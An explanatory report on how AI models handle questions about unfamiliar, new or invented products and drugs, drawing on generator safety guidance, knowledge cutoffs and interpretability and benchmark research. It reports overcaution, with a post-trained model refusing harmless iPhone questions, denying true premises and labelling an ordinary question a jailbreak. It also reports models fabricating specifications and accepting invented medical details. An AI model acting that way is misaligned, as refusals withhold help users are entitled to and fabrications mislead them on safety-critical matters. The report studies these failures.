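# Reasoning about unfamiliar products from their category when specific facts are missing

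## The problem and its basic terms

People often ask AI models about products on which the models have no specific information, such as a generator from a small importer, a drug that reached pharmacies last month, or a space heater sold under a new name. The models usually still have a good deal of information about products of the same kind. This report examines how far a model can reason from that information to the specific product.

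A user has just bought a portable generator of a brand the model has never seen. The power is out, it is raining, and the user asks whether the generator can run in the garage with the door open. The answer is no for any brand, because an engine that burns fuel gives off carbon monoxide, and an open door does not make the garage safe.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household products, also treats the danger as common to all portable generators. Every portable generator manufactured or imported since 14 May 2007, whatever the brand, must carry a danger label that forbids use inside a home or garage "EVEN IF doors and windows are open". An illustration in CPSC's *Generators and Engine Driven Tools* shows the user's exact case, a generator in a garage with the door open. CPSC's *Carbon Monoxide Information Center* advises keeping the generator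 outside and at least 20 feet away, and links more than 100 US deaths a year to portable generators.

The model has no information on how much carbon monoxide this generator emits, or whether it has a sensor that stops the engine when the gas builds up. The category doesn't settle either point, because generators differ. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, notes that some new portable generators have such a sensor and that some have engines that emit less of the gas. Even the maker's description may not be enough. *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator* (O'Neill, November 2026) describes a test of two units of an A-iPower generator with an advertised automatic shut-off. Both kept running in an enclosed space after carbon monoxide had reached the level at which they should have stopped. Nobody could have inferred this failure from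 the category. The advice about the garage stays the same, since, as O'Neill points out, these machines should be run outdoors anyway.

The "no" does depend on one fact about the product, that it burns fuel. Shops also sell large batteries with power sockets, sometimes called "solar generators", that have no engine or exhaust. Consumer Reports' *Best Portable Power Stations of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed* describes them as potentially cleaner and safer than conventional generators. A careful reply should therefore state this condition explicitly: if the product runs on gasoline, diesel or propane, it should stay out of the garage.

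### Two opposite errors

A model can fail this user by inventing a specification. It might reply that the generator has a carbon monoxide sensor, so running it for an hour in the garage with the door up is fine. This sounds plausible because other generators do have sensors, and the user can't easily tell it from a real specification. Here the invented sensor leads the model to approve a use it should have advised against.

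In the opposite failure, which looks much more responsible, the model replies that it has no information about this brand and suggests reading the manual. The reply is true, but the user is still standing in the rain beside a dry garage, and the model had enough information to warn them not to start the engine inside the garage.

A developer who works on only one of these errors may well make the other worse. A model trained hard against inventing product details may learn to say nothing about any unfamiliar brand, and rewarding it for full and helpful answers may bring the inventions back. To avoid both errors, the model should separate the parts of the user's question it can answer from the parts it can't. A good reply gives the warning first and without hedging. It can then add that the model has no information on whether this generator has a shut-off sensor, and that a sensor would not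 make it acceptable to use the generator in the garage.

### Why a model knows some products and not others

A language model is a program that produces text and gets most of its knowledge from text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training method with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses at the missing word are largely random. Each round of training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that better guesses become more likely. This first stage, pre-training, covers trillions of words and can take a supercomputer months, according to OpenAI. A second stage, post-training, makes the model safer and more usable. Habits such as adding a warning or admitting ignorance depend heavily on this stage.

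OpenAI says the weights hold patterns, not copies of the training texts. The link between generators and carbon monoxide recurs in manuals, news reports and safety leaflets, so training reinforces it repeatedly. But the fuel consumption of one particular generator may appear on a single page and leave almost no trace in the weights.

The model can complete a sentence whether or not it has the relevant fact. OpenAI's example has several acceptable endings ("right", "around", "back"). A sentence that starts with the generator's name and stops just before its wattage also has many plausible endings, but at most one is true. The model can therefore make up a specification without malfunctioning, because it is completing the sentence as it learned to do.

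Training data also has an end date, the *knowledge cutoff*. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may not be aware of later events. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed two dates for each model. The training data cutoff is where the data stops, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is the same or earlier, is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, these dates were July 2025 and February 2025. The training data probably covers the months in between thinly, because people keep writing about a new product long after its launch. Anthropic's help page gives the training data cutoff for Haiku 4.5 but the reliable knowledge cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

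Users then meet the model some months after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both cutoffs and 1 September 2026 for the release. Its successor came out on 9 November, the date on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the November version of Anthropic's *Models overview* still gives June as the cutoff. The newest Claude's knowledge was already four to five months old at release. The gap grows while a model remains in use. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than a year old.

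A model can lack information even about other models from the same developer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a notice in which Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 about the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5. According to the notice, the release came after Opus 5's cutoff, so the notice is the model's only source of information about it.

Cutoffs also differ between companies, so a fact can be too new for one model but not for another. Generac's *Pressure Washer Safety Campaign* (2026) describes a recall that the manufacturer expanded on 14 May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, two weeks before the expansion. The current Claude models have a June cutoff, so they could have learned of the expansion, but may not have.

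New facts can emerge about an old, well-known product. Weaver reported on 27 November 2026 that more than 210,000 plug-in carbon monoxide detectors had been recalled because they may fail to alert people to dangerous levels of the gas (*200K carbon monoxide detectors recalled over risk of serious injury, death*). A model with a June cutoff could have learned everything published about those detectors by then and still recommend one for a house next to a generator.

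A product can be unfamiliar for reasons other than being new. Some products are rare, such as a small importer's generator that may have been on sale for years with hardly anyone writing about it. Others have changed their name or have several. Generac's recall covers machines sold under the brand names Generac and DR Power, and someone who asks about a DR Power washer may never mention Generac. Other products do not exist, as when a user misremembers a model number or a researcher makes up a drug name to test the model. Rare and imaginary products can be hard for the model to tell apart because it has little or no information about either.

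### Terms

An *unfamiliar product* is a product, drug or device that the model has learned little or nothing specific about. A *post-cutoff product* is a real product released after the model's training data ends. An *invented product* is one that does not exist, whether someone made it up for a test or named it by mistake.

A *category-level property* is one that a product certainly or very likely has because it belongs to the category, such as a gasoline generator's carbon monoxide emissions. A *product-specific fact* varies within the category, such as whether a generator has a shut-off sensor, so someone has to know it or look it up for the particular product. Generac's recalled pressure washers illustrate both. Their engines emit carbon monoxide, as any such engine would, but the washers were recalled because the electronic start button can malfunction and start the machine by itself.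 A model could not infer that defect from general knowledge about pressure washers.

*Category inference* means concluding that a product has a property because products of its category have it: this is a fuel-burning generator, so it emits carbon monoxide. The inference needs two things to be true, that the product belongs to the category and that the category has the property. In symbols:

P(property) ≥ P(category) × P(property | category)

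The chance that a product has a property is at least the chance that it belongs to a category times the chance that a member of that category has the property. (It can be higher because products in other categories may also have the property.) Suppose the model assigns a 95 percent probability to the user's generator burning fuel. Practically every fuel-burning generator emits carbon monoxide, so the probability that this one does is at least about 95 percent. Now suppose half of such generators have a shut-off sensor. The same reasoning gives a figure near 50 percent, so nobody should run the generator in a garage on the assumption that it has a sensor. The difference between category-level properties and product-specific facts is therefore one of degree. It depends on how close to universal the property is within the category and how much certainty the decision needs.

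*Fabrication* is stating a product-specific fact that the model has no basis for, such as a nine-hour running time for an unfamiliar generator. The statement is still a fabrication if the generator happens to run for nine hours.

*Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that one does not know, as when the model replies that it has no figure for the running time. A single reply can abstain on the running time and still be firm about the garage. A *coarser answer* is a middle course, less specific but one that the model can support. For example, the model might say that portable generators typically run for some hours on a tank and that the exact time depends on the load.

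*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. If a model assigns an 80 percent chance that each of a hundred generators has an electric starter, and about eighty of them do, it is well calibrated on that question. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. If half the generators in a set had the starter, a model that assigned 50 percent to each one would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would not help anyone choose between them.

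### The steps of the task

For the generator in the garage, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Notice that the brand is unfamiliar. Otherwise the model has no reason to distrust a specification that comes out sounding fluent.
2. Work out the category from the name, the description or a photograph. What matters most here is whether the machine burns fuel or runs on a battery.
3. Decide which properties the category settles. Carbon monoxide is one, and the shut-off sensor is not. Regulators face a similar decision when they judge a new drug, device or chemical partly by others like it.
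4. Weigh the risk, and choose between a warning, a reassurance and neither. An unnecessary warning costs this user a wet walk across the yard, while a mistaken reassurance could kill them.
5. Choose how specific the answer should be, so that it goes as far as the model's knowledge and no further.
6. Look up the missing facts or ask the user. Many current models can search the web, but the tool is not always available; Anthropic notes that an organization's administrator can disable it. The warning should not have to wait for the search.
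7. Test whether a model does all this well. This step falls to developers and researchers, who have to check for both errors, because a model that never answers will also never fabricate.

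## Noticing that a product is unfamiliar

A model has no list of the products in its training data, so when a user types the name of a small importer's generator, the program can't look the name up and find it missing. Any sign that the product is unfamiliar has to come from the same calculation that produces the answer. The model's internal values must differ between names that appeared often in training and names that appeared rarely or never.

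Researchers can roughly estimate how familiar a model is with a product by counting how often the product's name appears in training text. *When helpfulness backfires* ranked 550 common drugs this way, counting their generic names in large public collections of training text. A model can't run that count on itself, though it would often need to. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), from Ai2, the research institute behind the open model Olmo 3, describes a test in which the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51 to 59 percent of the drugs.

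### Not answering as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the sign of unfamiliarity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. They broke the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable concept, and traced how features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced an answer.

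The researchers found that the model declines by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active from the start when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which represent a known entity or a known answer, and these suppress the default. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

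Changing the features changed the answer, which is better evidence than a correlation. One of the model's mistakes also suggests how the mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues think the name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model had no particular paper of his to offer.

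This mechanism seems badly suited to product names, because many of them join a famous brand to a model number that may be new. A question about a Generac machine launched last month resembles the Karpathy case more than the Batkin case. This is a guess, since the study did not test products. The study also covered only one small, now superseded model, and its tracing method captures only part of the calculation, even for short questions.

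### Answering in spite of a warning

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model sometimes answers even when it carries an internal sign that it should not. The study covered ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights).

A language model picks its next word by giving every entry in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues set aside the entries that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", and put all the others in a second group. Then they compared the best score in each group before the model had produced a single word:

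margin = (highest score among answering entries) − (highest score among abstaining entries)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

The test used 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The first has questions with no definite answer, the second has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions that take several steps to answer, some with a necessary document removed. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet the margin was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, meaning the models were heading for an answer anyway. That share ranged from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent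 in the worst.

To find out where this happens, the researchers used the fact that the margin closely approximates a sum of positive and negative contributions from the model's components. They attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to pull answerable and unanswerable questions further apart. They then pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Most gates moved as pushed. The components whose gates did not are the ones that matter for the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2 percent of the total.

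Components that favor answering are mostly in the model's earlier layers. Those that favor abstaining offset them only near the end, when the margin in favor of answering is often too large to overcome. For one unanswerable question, the late components of a small Qwen model reduced this margin only to +3.25, so the model answered.

When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the abstaining components, they traded one error for the other. Unsupported answers fell from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. They got better results from a small separate program that read the contribution of each component in the circuit and decided whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 points better than the sign of the margin, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7 percent. The models therefore contained more information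 about when to abstain than they used.

It is unclear how far the study's findings carry over to an unfamiliar generator. Its questions had no answer, or none in the text supplied, and Nguyen and colleagues expressly leave out wrong answers to answerable questions. The running time of a generator does have an answer, probably printed in its manual, that the model lacks. It seems likely that some of the same components are involved, but somebody would have to test this.

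### A direction for "I don't know"

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, came closer to the product case because they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in a name. One pair asked who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

At each layer, Qwen3-4B represents a question as a row of 2,560 numbers. The researchers took the average row for the fictional names, subtracted the average row for the real ones, and scaled the result to a standard length:

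direction = average(fictional names) − average(real names)

Sixty-four pairs were enough to compute this direction. The researchers then added or subtracted a multiple of it from the model's internal numbers while the model worked on 128 new pairs. Adding it in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, on questions about both real and fictional things. Subtracting it made the model answer more questions about things that do not exist. Adding or subtracting random directions did not have these effects.

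The same procedure gave a direction for ambiguous questions and another for harmful requests. Steering with any one of the three also changed how often the model abstained for the other reasons, so the directions overlap. If that holds for larger models, a developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests more often could also change how often it abstains for lack of knowledge when asked about a space heater. This is only a hypothesis, because Itai and colleagues steered a finished model rather than retraining it, but it would be easy to test by measuring both kinds of abstention before and after safety training.

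The experiment uses only fictional names to represent missing knowledge, so the researchers can be sure that the model has no facts about the novels. But because the experiment included no real novels unknown to the model, the direction can't distinguish novels that don't exist from real novels that didn't appear in training.

### Facts that appear once

A model may recognize a product and still lack the fact the user wants. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower limit on how often models should make errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be predicted from a pattern. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

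Facts that a model saw only once in training matter because, as Alan Turing showed, the one-off items in a sample indicate how much the sample has missed. Suppose a training collection has 1,000 statements of generators' running times, with 20 statements for each of 40 popular generators and one for each of 200 obscure ones. One-offs make up 20 percent of the collection, so about 20 percent of further statements from the same source should concern generators that have not come up before. If users ask about generators in the same proportions, the model has no basis for an exact figure in about one question out of five.

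The formal version subtracts some corrections, and holds with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-offs, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training statements and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million statements and 20 percent one-offs, the two middle corrections come to about 2 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model would still be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 statements, the third term is larger than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The generators above therefore illustrate the idea behind the theorem but are not a case of it.

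The theorem requires that no pattern predict the fact. A product's exact running time and the range of serial numbers in a recall come close to meeting this condition. The fact that a gasoline engine emits carbon monoxide does not, because thousands of texts about other engines support the same conclusion. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect errors about product-specific facts, but no reason to distrust inferences from a product's category.

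It also doesn't show that a finished assistant must make things up. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. It would have a large δ, which pre-training discourages but post-training could allow. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because of how models are tested. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. Only a guess can gain a point on those nine when the model doesn't know the answer, so developers who select for high scores also select for guessing. The same four researchers published a paper on accuracy tests in *Nature* in April 2026.

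As an example of guessing, they also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, one in January, one in June, and one in March or July, depending on how the date is read. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree may not reveal when it is guessing. Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons included a method of this type, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It did little better than chance at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, and for some models worse. It may work better on questions about birthdays and running times, where guesses can vary widely. With a yes-or-no question, such as whether a generator has a shut-off sensor, a model could easily give the same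 wrong guess every time.

### Measuring how often a model guesses

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. One of its scores, the "hallucination rate", is meant to measure how often a model guesses when it lacks the facts to answer.

The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10 has a rate of 50 percent, even though it is wrong on only 10 percent of all the questions. Another model that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 40 has the same rate but gives four times as many wrong answers.

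The rate can also make an overly cautious model look better than it is. If a model abstains when it could have answered correctly, the question is counted among those it did not answer correctly, and the abstention lowers the rate. A low rate therefore shows that a model seldom guesses, but not how often it withholds correct answers.

### Made-up details that pass as real

AA-Omniscience tests models with direct factual questions. Users more often mention a product in passing while asking about something else, so a model has to notice on its own that the name is unfamiliar.

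Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this with 300 medical cases written by physicians. Each case contained one invented detail, such as a syndrome or laboratory test. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82.7 percent of cases, and some confidently explained conditions that do not exist.

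The team then added a one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies. The average rate fell from 66 to 44 percent, and for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, it fell from 53 to 23 percent. Lowering the "temperature", which makes a model's choice of words less random, made no real difference. The caution supplied no medical facts, so the models that improved must already have had some basis for doubting the invented term, even though they went along with the user when there was no caution. This fits the evidence from inside the models.

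These numbers don't directly measure how often models noticed the invented detail, though. A model passed if it either expressed doubt about the detail or never mentioned it, so some passes may have come from models that noticed nothing. Every case also contained something false, so a model that doubted every unusual term would have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that a caution makes models less credulous, but it can't show how many real but rare tests the same caution would lead them to doubt.

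The models in that experiment are now old, but a larger study gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that Omar and colleagues followed up in 2026 by testing 20 models on 3.4 million prompts, which drew on hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and clinician-approved cases. Safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones when the fabrications were written in familiar clinical language.

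Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, put the names of Pokémon, the creatures of a Japanese game series, into medication lists to test whether language models could pick out the fabricated medications. These names are harder to catch than random strings of letters, which would be unfamiliar in every way, because Pokémon names occur all over the internet. A mechanism that responds to familiar names could treat the word as known even when the model knows of no such drug. To notice the problem, the model has to recognize that it knows the word as something else. Made-up names can also seem familiar because of their parts. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that models treated fictitious drugs with real class affixes as real.

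### Real products that a model rejects

A developer could respond to all this by training the model to be suspicious. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* what can happen when such training is careless. They built an automated search for odd behavior and ran it on several models, including Tülu 3, an open model that Ai2 made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1.

Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The phone went on sale in 2021, and the data behind Llama 3.1 runs to December 2023, so the phone was neither new nor obscure. Because Ai2 had published the post-training data, the researchers could search it for "iPhone 13", and they found several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of the phone. These examples were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse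 questions that contain "iPhone 13".

A keyword search can't prove that those examples caused the refusals, but the team ran an experiment on a similar behavior. The Tülu 3 data includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each with a reply that corrects it. The finished model also denied true premises. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he didn't. Murray and colleagues retrained models with different mixtures of examples. The false denials became rarer when they removed some of the corrections, or when they kept them and added similar questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false premises.

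That last result is encouraging for training models to handle unfamiliar products. Training a model only on invented products would risk the Franklin error. Adding real products, with questions in exactly the same form, should reduce false denials while having little effect on correct ones. This is harder for products released after the model's training cutoff, because the developer needs real products that the model has not learned about, and has to train it to admit that it doesn't know them without denying that they exist.

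Commercial models failed in related ways. One model, asked whether it remembered Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law, answered that this was "a fabricated jailbreak attempt", meaning a trick to get past its safety rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that 5+8=13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users see them. The failures became much rarer when the team included the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

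The sums show why denials need careful interpretation, because the model plainly had the right answer and its reply denied it anyway. When a model's reply denies that a product exists, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model detected an unfamiliar name or the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting people.

### New names and invented names

A model can notice that the generator's name is unfamiliar, and avoid guessing, but still make the mistake of concluding that the generator doesn't exist.

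The name of a real product launched after the cutoff is absent from the training data. So is a name that somebody made up this morning. From the name alone the two can look exactly the same, and no improvement in detecting unfamiliarity will separate them. In terms of probability:

P(new | unrecognized) / P(invented | unrecognized) = [P(unrecognized | new) / P(unrecognized | invented)] × [P(new) / P(invented)]

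The first factor on the right compares the model's chance of not recognizing a new product with its chance of not recognizing an invented one. It is close to 1 because the model fails to recognize nearly all of both, so not recognizing a name is almost no evidence of whether the product is new or invented. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the second factor, the ratio of new products to invented ones among those people ask about.

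Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about products and doesn't recognize the product in 100 of them. Of those 100, 60 concern real products released after its training cutoff, 30 concern real products too rare for it to have learned about, and 10 concern products that don't exist. If the model says that none of the 100 products exist, it is wrong 90 times. The same policy would make no errors on a test where every unfamiliar item is invented, like the one by Omar and colleagues. Tuning a model on such tests therefore trains it to ignore the possibility that an unfamiliar product is new.

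As a model ages, an unfamiliar product becomes more likely to be a new release than a user's mistake, because the number of post-cutoff products keeps growing while people have no particular reason to misremember model numbers more often. Denying that a product exists is already risky when the model launches and becomes riskier over time. Some developers now include a rule about post-cutoff claims in their models' instructions.

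When a model doesn't recognize a product, other evidence can help it judge whether the product exists. A user who reads the wattage off a label probably has a real machine in front of them. A model number that continues a manufacturer's sequence is more plausible than one that breaks it. Occasionally there is direct evidence that a product does not exist. Apple went from the iPhone 8 to the iPhone X, and many people remarked on the missing 9 at the time. A model that has learned this can say that Apple skipped the number, but an unfamiliar name alone is not evidence that a product doesn't exist.

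Recognizing a name doesn't prove that the thing exists, either. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to test AI models. She has since discussed it in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Such coverage can end up in training data, so later models may well recognize the name. A well-trained one should also know that the disease is made up.

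The model has no information on this generator's brand or model number. Its response should state that, without claiming that the product does or doesn't exist. The user may well have got the name wrong, but the warning about the garage applies either way.

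## Working out which category a product belongs to

A model that doesn't recognize a product can still reason about it if it can work out what kind of product it is. The name is often the first evidence and sometimes the only evidence, but some names are much more reliable than others. A committee chooses a drug's generic name partly so that readers can recognize its class, whereas a shop can call a large battery a "generator".

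### How drug names encode a class

Most prescription drugs have a brand name, which the company proposes, and a generic name for the active ingredient. In the US, the United States Adopted Names (USAN) Council assigns the generic names. According to Smith's *This is how generic drugs get their names*, generic names were once shortened chemical names, which were often unmanageable. The council instead combines a *class affix*, which related drugs share and which usually comes at the end, with a short part unique to the drug. In ampicillin, the class affix is -cillin and the unique part is ampi-. Naming bodies call the class affix a "stem", but some AI researchers use that word for the unique part.

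The unique part has no meaning, according to GaBI Online's *Guidelines released on USAN naming* (2020). The council chooses it mainly to avoid confusion with other drugs. The class affix can refer to a drug's chemical structure, its use or its action in the body. Imatinib, a cancer drug, ends in -tinib because it blocks tyrosine kinases, enzymes that pass signals inside cells. The longer ending -citinib marks drugs that block one family of these enzymes, the Janus kinases.

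These differences can mislead a reader who assumes every affix indicates what the drug treats. *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's list of the year's new drugs, includes brepocitinib, which treats dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. A reader who recognized -tinib from the cancer drug imatinib would have guessed that it treats cancer. Three others have the ending -mab, which describes their structure by marking them as antibodies. They treat an eye disease, a muscle-wasting disease and a disease in which bone grows in the wrong places. Their names also finish with a hyphen and four letters, as in bevacizumab-vikg, which don't indicate the class.

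A single affix can cover drugs with opposite effects. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) uses -nil for both drugs that activate the benzodiazepine receptor (agonists) and drugs that block it (antagonists), so one -nil drug might sedate a patient and another might reverse the sedation. The affix -nosine covers some antivirals and some cancer drugs.

New affixes are rare. Smith quotes Gail Karet, a scientist at the USAN program, who explains that the council assigns one only when a drug fits no existing group. A drug that works in a new way can therefore carry an old, broad affix. The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the council's list, warns in *United States Adopted Names approved stems* that the list is not exhaustive, so an ending missing from it may still mean something.

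Brand names follow none of these rules. A reader can't tell from "Juvmo" that it treats Parkinson's disease, or from "Foundayo" that it is for weight loss. Some brand names contain a hint, such as "Tauklarify", which doctors use in brain scans to look for deposits of the protein tau. Others are misleading. "Hovilpri" is one letter short of ending in -pril, the suffix shared by a large family of blood pressure drugs, but it has nothing to do with blood pressure.

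### The example of Hovilpri

The FDA approved Hovilpri, a tablet containing pritelivir, on 9 October 2026. The newest Claude models have a June cutoff, so their training data can't include the approval. It may well cover the ingredient, though, because scientists had been publishing on pritelivir for years. Someone who asks about "Hovilpri" could therefore get a worse answer than someone who uses the generic name printed on the same box.

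A model that had learned neither name could still infer from -vir that pritelivir is an antiviral drug, but not which virus it treats. The FDA's 2026 list has three other products with "vir" in an ingredient's name. Ensitrelvir helps prevent COVID-19 after contact with an infected person, islatravir is part of a combination for HIV, and bulevirtide treats hepatitis delta.

Pritelivir treats sores caused by the herpes simplex virus in adults with weakened immune systems whose infection has not responded to other drugs. If the user mentions herpes, a model might reason from the familiar herpes drugs acyclovir, valacyclovir and famciclovir, which also end in -vir. Reuters reports in *US FDA approves Asahi Kasei's drug for persistent herpes infections* (2026) that a viral enzyme has to activate the older first-line drugs, and that mutations can disrupt this step and make the virus resistant.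 Kariyawasam-Chavez (2026) notes in *FDA Approves Pritelivir for Refractory HSV Lesions in Immunocompromised Adults* that virus resistant to acyclovir also resists valacyclovir, and usually famciclovir. A model that put pritelivir in the same group would expect it to fail as well, and so would be wrong on the question that matters most to these patients, which is whether the drug can work against resistant virus.

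In fact, pritelivir has a different target, the helicase-primase complex, which the virus uses to copy its DNA. The approval rests on a trial of 101 patients whose infections had not responded to conventional antivirals. All sores healed within 28 days in 63 percent of those who took pritelivir, against 34 percent of those who received a treatment chosen by their doctors. Everyone in the trial knew who was taking which treatment, which calls for some caution about the size of the difference.

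The rest of the generic name is a weak clue that pritelivir is not closely related to the older drugs. Acyclovir and valacyclovir both end in -cyclovir, but pritelivir does not. Ensitrelvir shares the ending -trelvir with nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid, and both block the same coronavirus enzyme. A reader should look for the longest ending the new drug shares with known ones, and trust the comparison less when only the last three letters match.

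None of this gives the practical details. Kariyawasam-Chavez reports that certain medicines for stomach acid can reduce the amount of pritelivir in the body and make it less effective. Patients should take pritelivir at least 2 hours before or 12 hours after H2 blockers, one type of these medicines. Ensitrelvir strongly inhibits an enzyme that breaks down many medicines, according to its label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), so patients must not combine it with the cholesterol drug simvastatin or many other medicines. The label also warns of possible harm to a fetus.

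A reader can't determine the dose from the tablet's strength alone. FDA records list Hovilpri only as a 100 mg tablet. In the trial, patients took 400 mg on the first day and 100 mg a day after that, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial on Efficacy and Safety of Pritelivir Tablets*. A guess of one tablet a day would therefore have been right for every day but the first.

### What models do with a class affix

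In *What's in a Name?*, posted in June 2026, Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues tested whether language models use class affixes, and how much of their apparent drug knowledge comes from them. The researchers took 653 of the example drugs in the AMA's list of affixes. For each drug, they made up a fictitious one by replacing the unique part of the name, and a nonsense word by replacing the affix as well. Ampicillin, for instance, became "dimicillin" and "dimiglimto". They searched the web to make sure none of the fictitious drugs existed.

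The team gave these names to ten models, ranging from small open models, some with extra medical training, to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, fast commercial models from OpenAI and Google. In one task, the model identified the drug by choosing among the definition that matched the affix, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the other, it answered an open question about whether the drug was effective for a particular condition. Another model judged whether that answer treated the drug as real, and agreed with human judges in 92 percent of the 300 cases they checked.

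Models chose the matching definition more often for fictitious drugs than for nonsense words, and more often treated the fictitious drugs as real. This effect was stronger in the larger models in the multiple-choice task. Two of the medical models, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, often accepted real drugs, fictitious drugs and nonsense words as real in the open questions. The affix had a similar effect when the researchers attached it to an everyday word, as in "tablecillin". Models told to reason before answering accepted fewer fictitious drugs but also rejected a few more real ones.

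Choosing the penicillin definition for "dimicillin" isn't obviously a mistake. The correct option is "non-existent drug" because dimicillin doesn't exist, but a real penicillin approved last week would look the same to the model, and for that drug the penicillin definition would be correct. Ai2 similarly says of the study that relying on the affix isn't necessarily a problem, but becomes one when it replaces knowledge about the specific drug. A good answer in both cases would be "The name suggests a penicillin-type antibiotic, but I have no information on this drug", but the multiple-choice task had no such option.

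### Separating the affix from knowledge of the drug

The researchers then tried to measure how much of a model's response to a real drug comes from the affix. For each drug they compared the model's probability of choosing the right definition, or of answering yes to the open question, under different versions of the name:

affix score = (A − N) / (R − N)

Here R is the probability for the real name, A is the probability for a name that combines a made-up unique part with the real affix, and N is the probability for a nonsense word. The score is the share of the real name's effect that the affix produces on its own, averaged over ten made-up versions of each name.

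Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.70 for dimicillin and 0.10 for dimiglimto. The affix score is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, so three quarters of the effect comes from -cillin. If ampiglimto gets 0.14, the score for the unique part, ampi-, is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both parts occur together, and the researchers treat it as knowledge of the particular drug.

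The researchers classified a drug as affix-driven if the affix had the highest of the three scores by at least 0.1, and as drug-specific if the whole name did. They put it in the "no signal" group if the model barely or inconsistently distinguished the real name from nonsense. They did this for three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Meditron3 is a version of Qwen2.5 with extra medical training.

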